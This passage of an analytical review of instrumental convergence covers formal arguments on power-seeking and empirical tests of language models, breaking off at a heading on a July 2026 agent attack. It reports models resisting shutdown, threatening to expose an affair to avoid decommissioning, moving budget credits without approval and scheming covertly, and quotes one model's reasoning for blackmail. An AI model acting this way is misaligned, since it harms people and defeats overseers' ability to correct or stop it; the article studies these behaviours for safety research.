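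Thorstad argues that the gap is larger than this suggests. In the formal sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which might be to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. The theorems also can't show how far an agent would go to keep its options open. Gallow also finds some bias towards keeping options open in his study of agents with randomly chosen desires. But he points out that getting rid of people might close options off, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

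Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer to proving claim (c), that the result will be disastrous for people, because their agent strips the region where people live. They reach this conclusion by assuming that the agent cares little about that region and can gain from taking what is in it. Turner and colleagues assume much less about the agent's goals, so they prove less about what happens to people.

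In a 2025 formal analysis, Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about what it wants. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if the agent already has a good chance of gaining almost complete control.

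## Gallow's agent with randomly chosen desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's list more directly than Turner and colleagues, who counted goals in particular model worlds. He asks which items on the list people could still predict if they knew nothing about what a superintelligence wanted. Gallow imagines an ideally rational agent called Sia, draws its desires at random, and works out which choices become more likely. He finds support for only one of the five items, the tendency of an agent to keep its existing goals.

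### How Gallow draws the desires

Sia's desires give a number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are random, but they meet three conditions:

- Sia isn't expected to value any outcome more than any other.
- Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it.
- Learning how much Sia values some outcomes gives no information about how much it values the rest.

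Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

An outcome in this model includes the choice that led to it, so stealing a paperclip and buying one are different outcomes, and Sia may value them differently. Gallow wants this level of detail because an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to stop calculating in order to destroy humanity, and a coarser model would rule out that preference from the start.

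Gallow first shows that in any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. If the only options are to seize a power station or leave it alone, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Random desires favour some choices only when there are at least three options, or when one choice leads to others.

### Leaving less to chance

Suppose there are four outcomes, A, B, C and D, and Sia's value for each is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Sia can choose A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D.

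The coin toss is worth the average of C and D, and an average of two random numbers is seldom extreme. A single number exceeds 0.8 in 20% of cases, but the average of two does so in only 8%. To be Sia's first choice, the coin toss has to beat both A and B. If it is worth $m$, the chance that A and B are both worth less is $m^2$, so the chance that the coin toss is best is

$$\mathbb{E}[m^2] = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{24} = \tfrac{7}{24} \approx 29\%.$$

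Here 1/4 is the square of the mean of $m$, and 1/24 is the variance of $m$. Each of the sure options is best in 17/48 of cases, or about 35%, so the bias is small.

Gallow proves the general result that, when values follow a bell curve, Sia is less likely to choose an option the more it leaves to chance. In his own example, Sia's chances of choosing each of three options are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that with $n$ options, Sia chooses each with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% when there are three. The coin toss helps to explain this minimum. If it were instead a lottery over thousands of outcomes, it would nearly always be worth about 1/2, and it would be best only when A and B were both worth less than that, which happens a quarter of the time.

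The bias can become much larger with more options. If Sia could choose among 99 sure outcomes and one coin toss, the coin toss would be best in only about 0.04% of cases, instead of the 1% expected if every option were equally likely to be best. This is because at least one of the sure outcomes would almost always be worth close to 1.

But Gallow doubts that this bias favours the items on Bostrom's list. Sia can't predict what it would choose after becoming more intelligent, so improving itself may leave more to chance. If Sia is very disruptive, the future might be more predictable without it. Human extinction might make later events easier to predict, but the outcome of trying to cause it would depend on how people fought back.

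His doubts are less convincing about resources. People often use spare resources to make a result more certain, as when an airline carries extra fuel. Getting the resources may also leave less to chance, depending on how risky it is to get them.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will choose the first prize. There are three results: keeping its desires and taking the first prize, keeping them and taking the second, and changing them and taking the first. If Sia's values for these results come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

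Gallow expects a similar bias in many other decisions, but not all. He imagines that Sia wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Each press makes Sia want to press the right-hand button instead, and pressing that one restores the original desire. Sia can't get what it wants unless it lets its desires change.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. But Gallow's calculation doesn't depend on such a requirement, because Sia compares the results by the desires it has before any change, and by that standard keeping those desires is better more often than not.

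An agent with random desires is also more likely to make choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. On the first day it compares that day's prize with the best of the nine to come, so it waits in 90% of cases. Gallow finds a bias towards waiting both in an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it and in one that predicts what it will want to do later and chooses accordingly. Philosophers disagree about which way of choosing is rational.

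A bias towards having more choices can work against survival. Gallow's example is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can stop, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If it may pull the trigger up to nine times, it has ten possible plans, nine of which start with pulling the trigger. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any of the ten, it pulls the trigger at least once in 90% of cases.

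This example works because the safe option ends the game, leaving Sia with nothing more to decide. Outside such games, surviving usually leaves an agent with more choices to make than dying does, so the bias would normally favour survival, though Gallow is right that this isn't guaranteed.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

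### Whether random desires are a fair test

Developers don't choose an AI's desires at random. This could make Bostrom's conclusion either stronger or weaker.

The case for instrumental convergence could be stronger without Gallow's third condition, which excludes nearly all the goals that people worry about. An agent that likes paperclips will value a world with 101 of them a little more than a world with 100. Sia, Gallow's agent, is as likely to prefer 100 as 101, because its value for one world has no connection with its value for the other. If desires have no pattern, having more of something is as likely to be bad as good, so it isn't surprising that resources turn out not to be generally useful. Goals such as making a profit, curing diseases or proving theorems do have a pattern, and an agent could use extra resources for any of them. But developers also try to make their systems care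 about people and obey the law, which Sia would do only by luck.

Gallow could answer that he took the random draw from his opponents' own argument. If the orthogonality thesis leaves people ignorant of what a superintelligence would want, they can't assume that it would want more of anything. But Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one, which leads them to exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Gallow's results are a strong objection to any argument that infers catastrophe from ignorance alone, but a much weaker one to an argument that starts from the goals training is likely to produce. He recommends more empirical work on what those goals are likely to be.

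A defender of the thesis might also say that small biases add up, but they do so only if the decisions are different enough, or if there are many agents whose desires vary independently. If an agent had a 1% chance of doing something disastrous at each of 100 independent decisions, the chance that it would do so at least once would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Sia's desires, however, stay the same after the initial draw, so if it faces the same decision 100 times, it will choose the same way every time, and the total risk remains 1%. Developers do build many AI systems, though systems with similar training may well have similar desires.

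Random desires could be dangerous even without any bias. By Gallow's lower bound, if Sia had three options and one was to overpower humanity, it would choose to do so at least a quarter of the time. Tarsney writes that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". How dangerous Sia is therefore depends on how many of its options are disastrous, which Gallow's results can't determine.

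### Tarsney on when power is worth seeking

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) criticized the existing mathematical arguments for power-seeking. Tarsney agrees that these arguments assume a good deal about the agent's goals and surroundings, and looks for a more general result. His agent also has random goals, but it cares only about final outcomes, not how it reaches them.

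Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. Suppose one agent can only toss a fair coin between two outcomes, while another can choose any odds from 50/50 to 90/10. The second agent has more power because it can do everything the first can and more.

Gallow proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it leaves open everything the other does and something more. Suppose one path leads to outcome A and another lets the agent choose between A and B. Half of agents prefer B and take the second path. The other half prefer A, which they can reach by either path, so if they toss a coin, 75% of all agents take the second path. In Gallow's model, reaching A by one path is a different outcome from reaching it by the other, so the figure falls to two thirds.

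If an option extends the agent's range in every direction, an agent that cares about outcomes at all will choose it. This result doesn't depend on drawing goals at random. Tarsney thinks it lends some support to several of Bostrom's goals:

- A dead agent can no longer affect anything, and a living one could usually get the same result by doing nothing.
- An agent can ignore free information if it turns out to be useless.
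- Money, energy and computing power help with so many goals that they come close to extending the range in every direction.

Gallow objected that some definitions of power make it trivial that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results, though elementary, imply that an agent may accept a loss or a risk to gain power. Suppose an agent has an expected utility of 0.6 now, would have 0.8 with more power, and would have 0 if it tried to gain power and failed. It should try whenever the chance of failure is below 25%.

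However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict what random agents will do in every such case. A raffle with ten prizes shows why. An agent can either remove one prize and have an equal chance of each of the other nine, or keep all ten and make one three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the agent's chance of getting something it wants.

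| What the agent wants | Remove one prize | Favour one prize |
|---|---|---|
| Any prize except one | 100% | 92% |
| Only one of the prizes | 11% | 25% |

An easily pleased agent does better by removing the one bad prize, while a hard-to-please agent does better by favouring the good one. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let anyone predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

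The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could serve an agent's goals better, whatever they are, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. A superintelligence with no serious rivals might have such a chance, but an AI in a world of many competing powers, like the present one, would not. Seeking power would expose that AI to great risks and mean giving up other things it might want, such as the AI equivalent of a quiet private life, so instrumental convergence might predict very little about it.

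An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power would limit another's. His theorems therefore don't establish claim (c), that the result will be disastrous, though under fairly narrow conditions they do support claim (b), that capable agents will pursue widely useful means.

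### Sharadin on promoting a goal

Sharadin questions whether gaining resources "promotes" almost any goal. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument in three steps. An agent has a reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence might have. So almost any superintelligence has a reason to acquire them.

Sharadin accepts the opening step, as most philosophers do, but he thinks the claim about resources depends on what it means to promote a goal. One account defines promotion in terms of probability, and another in terms of how well an action fits a goal. He argues that neither supports Bostrom's conclusion, and that people needn't be frightened by the argument unless someone finds an account that does.

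The Riemann machine would be more likely to reach its goal if it had the world's computers, but trying to seize them could make success less likely. Having them would raise its chance of an answer from 60% to 95%, while attempting a takeover that had only a 30% chance of working would lower that chance to 35.5%.

A defender of instrumental convergence can avoid the dispute about what "promotes" means by using expected utility, as Tarsney does. On this approach, the machine should attempt a takeover if that gives it the best chance of an answer. This meets Sharadin's demand for a clearer account. But the defender then has to estimate the odds in each situation, and can no longer claim that extreme amounts of resources are worth pursuing for almost any goal.

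### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon examine a shorter argument, which concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both premises but think the argument is invalid, because the claim about losing control assumes a humanlike intelligence that can reflect on its goals, while the orthogonality thesis assumes only skill at reaching a given goal.

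Müller and Cannon doubt that skill at reaching goals is enough to make an AI an existential risk. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, has superhuman skill of that kind but poses no such risk. They ask how a chess program, which knows nothing about the world beyond the board, could even begin to consider anything else.

Defenders can answer by using "skill at reaching goals" in both premises, as long as the skill is broad enough. Müller and Cannon themselves quote a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". A system with this ability in environments containing people could plan for their attempts to stop it. It might also be able to reflect on its goals, but it could judge any revision by the goals it already had. AlphaZero is harmless because its skill is confined to board games, not because it can't reflect on whether winning matters.

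This reply removes the charge of invalidity, but the argument still doesn't establish how large the risk is. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a summary posted for criticism, the argument concludes that a superintelligence "might" have a goal at odds with human existence. Writers on AI risk appeal to instrumental convergence to argue that this is likely.

### From useful power to catastrophe

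The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has made one of the most detailed attempts to do this. His argument, as Thorstad presents it, makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
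4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost power completely.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad focuses on the claims about alignment and power-seeking because people usually defend them by appealing to instrumental convergence. He points out that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Carlsmith's conclusion requires an AI that cares far too little about people losing control, or that has another goal that could become valuable enough to outweigh that concern.

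Thorstad argues that the known failures of training are much milder. In one case, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. In another, an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful went on to deforest places where they were scarce. He says that no known example of an unintended learned goal comes close to one that would lead an AI to disempower humanity.

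He also objects to treating an agent's values as if they could easily have been rearranged. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of rearranging his values would lead to a crime. But listing more crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one. The same would be true of an AI that had learned decent values from reasonably good training.

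This objection does less damage to Carlsmith's argument than Thorstad suggests. Thorstad asks for proof that "a wide range of intelligent agents" would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but Carlsmith claims only that *some* misaligned systems would seek it in high-impact ways. A single system could be enough if nobody was able to stop it. Carlsmith also limits his claim about incentives to agents pursuing "problematic objectives", which he says, in a passage Tarsney quotes, will generally have incentives to gain power, "other things equal". Thorstad's law-abiding pedestrian isn't such an agent. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised it to more than 10%, so he doesn't need power-seeking to be the normal result of building an AI.

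Past failures were mild, but that is also weak evidence about more capable systems. The agent with the bucket on its head operated in a tiny simulated garden and could not have harmed anyone, however bad its goal was. Thorstad's better evidence is that language models understand human morality well and are much less prone than simpler systems to exploit a badly worded goal. Bostrom's answer to Pinker applies here too, since a system can understand what people value without valuing it. But even if Carlsmith needs only some systems to go badly wrong, he still has to show that training will produce a few whose goals are bad enough. Instrumental convergence can't establish this, so he needs evidence about how trained systems behave when pursuing a goal conflicts with what people want.

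## Language models tested for instrumental goals

Language models now provide some of that evidence. Researchers have put them in situations where breaking a rule or avoiding shutdown would help with a task. In some of these tests, models have carried on working after a shutdown notice, moved money without approval or threatened to reveal an affair. There are at least four possible explanations:

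- The model reasons from a goal to a means. Like Russell's coffee robot, it avoids shutdown because it can't finish its task while it is off.
- It imitates stories. Its training text includes novels in which an AI fights for its life, and it may be continuing the scene as a novelist would.
- It has a habit of finishing tasks. Training has rewarded completed work so often that the model carries on without weighing anything up.
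- It misreads its instructions, for example by taking the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle.

Staying on is an instrumental goal only if the model reasons that staying on would help it achieve another goal. Instrumental reasoning and misread instructions can both explain the same behavior, since a model might misread its instructions and then reason correctly from the wrong goal.

### Written scenarios

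Yufei He and colleagues built an early test, InstrumentalEval, for their 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. It has 76 scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. The model being tested answers in writing, and another language model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour.

He and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback (people's ratings of answers). A model rewarded for results might learn to seek whatever helps it get them. But finished models also differ in size, data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Developers also commonly use reinforcement learning to train on human feedback, so the two groups overlap in method. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of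 Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, in which more reinforcement learning from human feedback made models express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same 76 scenarios to test one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at different stages of its training. The model was trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The main judge, GPT-4o, found instrumental behaviour in 19 of the 76 answers (25%) after the training on examples and in 29 (38%) after the training on pairs. The number rose to 35 (46%) at step 200 of reinforcement learning and fell to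 9 (12%) by the end.

So reinforcement learning didn't make the answers steadily more instrumental. It may not have caused most of the early rise, since 10 of the 16 extra cases appeared before it began. The versions tested just before and just after step 200 scored 34% and 38%, so the peak may be partly due to chance. The evidence for the later fall is stronger. Between the example stage and the end of training, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the number of scenarios that produced instrumental answers fell from 27 to 17.

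The judging was less reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same answers and agreed with GPT-4o 69% of the time on average, but only 55% at step 200, when coin tosses would have produced 50% agreement. Alparslan and colleagues limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. A model that had learned to produce longer reasoning might reach the limit before it got to a plan, which would make it look safer than it was.

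Some of the scenarios also steer the model towards the behaviour being tested. In one, an AI organizing a climate conference learns that sceptics may disrupt it, and the prompt invites it to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that suggests such steps may just be answering the question.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect the results of this test. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short endings to each scenario. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent and comply with anyone who overrode it. With the 30-billion-parameter Instruct version of Qwen3, the judge found instrumental behaviour in 81.69% of answers with the encouraging ending and 2.82% with the restraining one. For the raw version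 of the same model, which had no training in following instructions, the rates were closer, at 60% and 25%.

This is good evidence that instructions can control what these models write, but weak evidence for instrumental convergence. The encouraging ending tells the model to preserve its ability to act, so the model can follow that instruction without inferring that doing so would be useful.

A fairer test would give the model a goal and let it find the means. *SchemeArena* (2026) comes closer to this. It tests for "scheming", which broadly means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. Four models schemed in 22% to 32% of cases when they had no explicit goal and were under no pressure. An explicit long-term goal raised the rates to between 74% and 81%. The models included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are both well behind current systems.

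An increase that large suggests that goals matter, as instrumental convergence predicts. But a dramatic long-term goal could also make the prompt read more like the opening of a story. Something other than a stated goal must also account for the 22% to 32%.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

The most informative results come from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on seven tasks that resemble ordinary office work on a simulated company computer. In one task, the model has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the service down and request more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it has to finish some analyses before its machine shuts down, and could interfere with the shutdown.

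Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, and the prompt never points the model to the shortcut. A program checks what the model did to the files and accounts, so the main result doesn't depend on another model's judgment of what the tested model wrote.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran every task under eight conditions, three times for each model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table shows the count for each condition, some calculated from differences reported in the paper.

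| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, and the model is told that it is monitored | 6 |
| Forbidden, and success is critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes also described as existential | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, and the official route is blocked | 37 |

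When the policy permitted the shortcut, models took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it didn't. Neither imitation of stories nor misreading of the policy readily explains this difference, because the scene was equally dramatic and the policy was the same in both conditions. A habit of finishing tasks might explain it, but a habit flexible enough to pick out only the useful shortcuts would be hard to distinguish from pursuing a goal.

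The rules also affected the models' behavior. In the 840 runs where the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, they took the shortcut 17 times, or 2%. That rate makes them look somewhat more compliant than they are, because the shortcut offers little advantage when the official route works. When the official route was blocked, the rate rose to 18%. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department could sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle but reported the remaining shortfall and left the task unfinished.

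A run without a shortcut does not necessarily show restraint, since the model may have looked for one and failed to find it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 apparent shortcuts and judged that 83 were real and aimed at the task. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy before breaking or bending it. In 78, the model connected the shortcut with the task in its own words.

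Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, each taking a shortcut in about 17% of its runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut, though zero cases in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. In a smaller follow-up that blocked the official route, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle.

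These results modestly support claim (b), that capable agents will pursue widely useful means. Models sometimes gather resources or keep a machine running because it helps with a task. But they mostly don't when a clear rule forbids it, and raising the stakes made no noticeable difference. The test also can't show convergence, because each task had its own shortcut.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

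The best-known shutdown test comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

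The models had instructions to solve the problems but none to accept shutdown, which makes those figures less alarming. When Palisade added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade made clear that it should allow shutdown even with the task unfinished, and to 2% when Palisade told it that this took priority over "literally any other instruction".

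The instruction's placement also seems to matter. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording *raised* Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Palisade tried its instructions in both the user's message and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), so the two reports probably describe different versions of the test.

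In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposed ambiguous instructions as a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version of the test 1,000 times. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so even pausing to save its work counted as failure.

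| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice | 7% |
| In advance, to allow shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. The researchers had explained how to comply as well as what took priority, because Gemini sometimes stopped doing anything, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown.

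Gemini's written reasoning supports the idea that it misread the situation. Of the runs in which it had no advance warning and failed to comply, a third included speculation that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Gemini failed less often after a warning, but 89% of those failures included the same speculation. One of the investigators compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game might assume that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

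Google DeepMind concluded that the test gives little evidence that models value survival for its own sake. That seems right, because a model that did should also resist shutdown after finishing its task, and none of the three models resisted then. But Russell's coffee robot doesn't value survival for its own sake either, and it would also shut down without resisting once it had delivered the coffee. A model that resists while it has problems to solve and complies when it has none behaves much as Russell predicted.

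A reader made a similar point in a comment on the DeepMind post. He thought the models had recognized that shutdown would hinder their task but gave priority to explicit instructions, and he doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful method a future system might find. One of the investigators accepted that the models showed a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because of the task it has just received. He was more worried about models with lasting goals that nobody gave them. He argued that much of the danger becomes manageable if a sentence in the prompt can reliably set a model's priorities.

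The disagreement is partly about which dangers to fear. Narrow instrumental reasoning deserves attention because it could do great harm if a powerful system had a badly chosen task. But a danger is much less serious if a clear instruction can remove it.

Palisade's researchers agree that the models resisted largely to complete their task, and say they never claimed to have found a survival drive. They argue that ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation, because clear instructions didn't eliminate resistance in every model they tried. They add that a persistent experimenter can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain what caused the behaviour.

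That warning is fair, but it also applies to prompts that produce bad behaviour. Palisade reports finding the resistance in about the second set-up it tried, which suggests that it wasn't rare. The later results for Grok 4 are harder to attribute to unclear wording, because its resistance rate was 67% even with a plain instruction. Grok 4 may have a strong habit of finishing tasks, or it may simply follow instructions badly.

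### Blackmail in fictional emails

In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Among the earlier Claude models with rates given in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%.

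Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and varied the reasons they had to misbehave. TechTalks' *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study* describes two triggers: a threat to shut the model down or replace it, and a conflict between its assigned goal and a change in the company's direction. Some models misbehaved when only one trigger was present.

Misbehaviour in a conflict over goals fits instrumental reasoning quite well, since the model could serve its goal by stopping the person who threatened it. Misbehaviour under a threat alone is harder to interpret. The model may have valued its own survival, but a model that expects to do useful work later also has an instrumental reason to keep running. It might also have recognized the scenario as the start of a familiar story and continued it.

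The models' own explanations often resemble Omohundro's reasoning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model whose goal was to serve American interests. It wrote that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability" and decided to use the affair as leverage, while acknowledging that this might count as blackmail. But written reasoning isn't proof of what caused the behaviour, because a model imitating a scheming AI from a novel would write the scheming thoughts too.

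Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. Real executives seldom leave evidence of an affair in the inbox of the system they are about to switch off, and the model had few other ways to protect its goal. If models recognized the set-up as fiction, their behaviour might be a poor guide to what they would do at work. The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, reports that they behaved worse when they concluded that the situation was real, which is evidence against the idea that they were only role-playing. But the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, and the features that led a model to write that the scene was real may also have made it more likely to threaten someone. The broader suggestion that models misbehave only in fiction is no longer tenable, because OpenAI's agents attacked a real company in July 2026.

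### Why Claude threatened people

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic investigated the blackmail by changing how they trained Claude. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had not covered the kind of situation in which it occurred. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools on its own. They now think this gap was largely responsible. They suggest that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in stories do.

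Part of their evidence for imitation comes from a related scenario in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the name makes no difference to what would help the AI reach its goal. But this result doesn't rule out reasoning from goal to means. If safety training had taught restraint to a character called Claude, a model reasoning that way would also behave worse under another name, because the restraint would be weaker.

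Training on stories gives stronger evidence. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Stories alone also helped. This is what one would expect if the original behaviour came from stories about AIs that behave badly, but good examples might improve a model's conduct whatever had caused the bad conduct.

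Training Claude on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations worked surprisingly badly, lowering the average rate of misbehavior across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to 3%. Training on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice worked about as well and used far less text.

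Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The older rates therefore don't describe current Claude models, but a perfect score on a famous test is only limited evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved considerably more often than Opus 4.5 in less similar situations.

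If the model was mainly imitating stories about AI, the blackmail is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it first appeared. The behavior is still dangerous, because a model imitating a ruthless AI will send real threats if it has access to a real inbox. But the remedy would be different, since developers can change the stories a model learns from but can't use training to change the fact that staying on is useful for achieving goals.

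### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

No single test so far distinguishes between all four explanations, but combining existing tests could. Researchers could give the same models a long task on a simulated company computer, interrupt it with a shutdown notice, and change one feature at a time. The table shows what each explanation would mainly predict.

| Explanation | Another system will finish the task just as well | Nothing in the prompt resembles a story | The priority of shutdown is unmistakable |
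|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from goal to means | Resistance falls sharply | Little change | Falls only if the model values obedience more than the task |
| Imitation of stories | Little change | Falls sharply | Depends on the story |
| Habit of finishing | Little change | Little change | Some resistance remains |
| Misread instructions | Little change | Little change | Disappears |

The promise that another system will do the task is the condition most relevant to instrumental convergence. If a model avoids shutdown only to get the task done, it should stop doing so when another system will do the task equally well. *Instrumental Choices* applied the same principle with a shortcut that was permitted but useless, which nearly eliminated the behaviour.

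To test for convergence itself, researchers would also have to vary the goal. They could ask a model to cure a disease, balance accounts or write poems, and in another test to use as little electricity as possible, a goal that shutdown would serve. A model with only instrumental reasons to survive should resist shutdown for most of these goals but allow it when the goal is to save electricity. A model that valued survival for its own sake might resist even then. Ideally, some of the goals would come from training instead of the prompt, as one commenter on the DeepMind post suggested, because Carlsmith's argument and most others are about goals that a system has in every situation.

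*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for a preference for survival by checking whether a model's decisions contradict one another. The model considers the same software replacement twice, once as the newcomer and once as the system to be replaced. If it recommends the better system in the first role but finds reasons to keep the worse one in the second, the facts of the case can't explain the difference. In work by Potter and colleagues (2026), some models also acted to preserve *other* models. A model doesn't need another model to survive unless the other one is helping with its task, so this behaviour looks more like imitation, or perhaps a kind of loyalty learned from human writing, than pursuit of an instrumental goal.

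Experiments like these would have to be large. Models took a forbidden shortcut in about 2% of ordinary runs. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would require roughly 2,300 runs in each condition, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had 210.

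## OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set up the test to measure the agents' skill at cybersecurity, not to find out whether they would seek resources or resist control.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Both organisations study the risks of advanced AI.

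### From an impossible task to an attack

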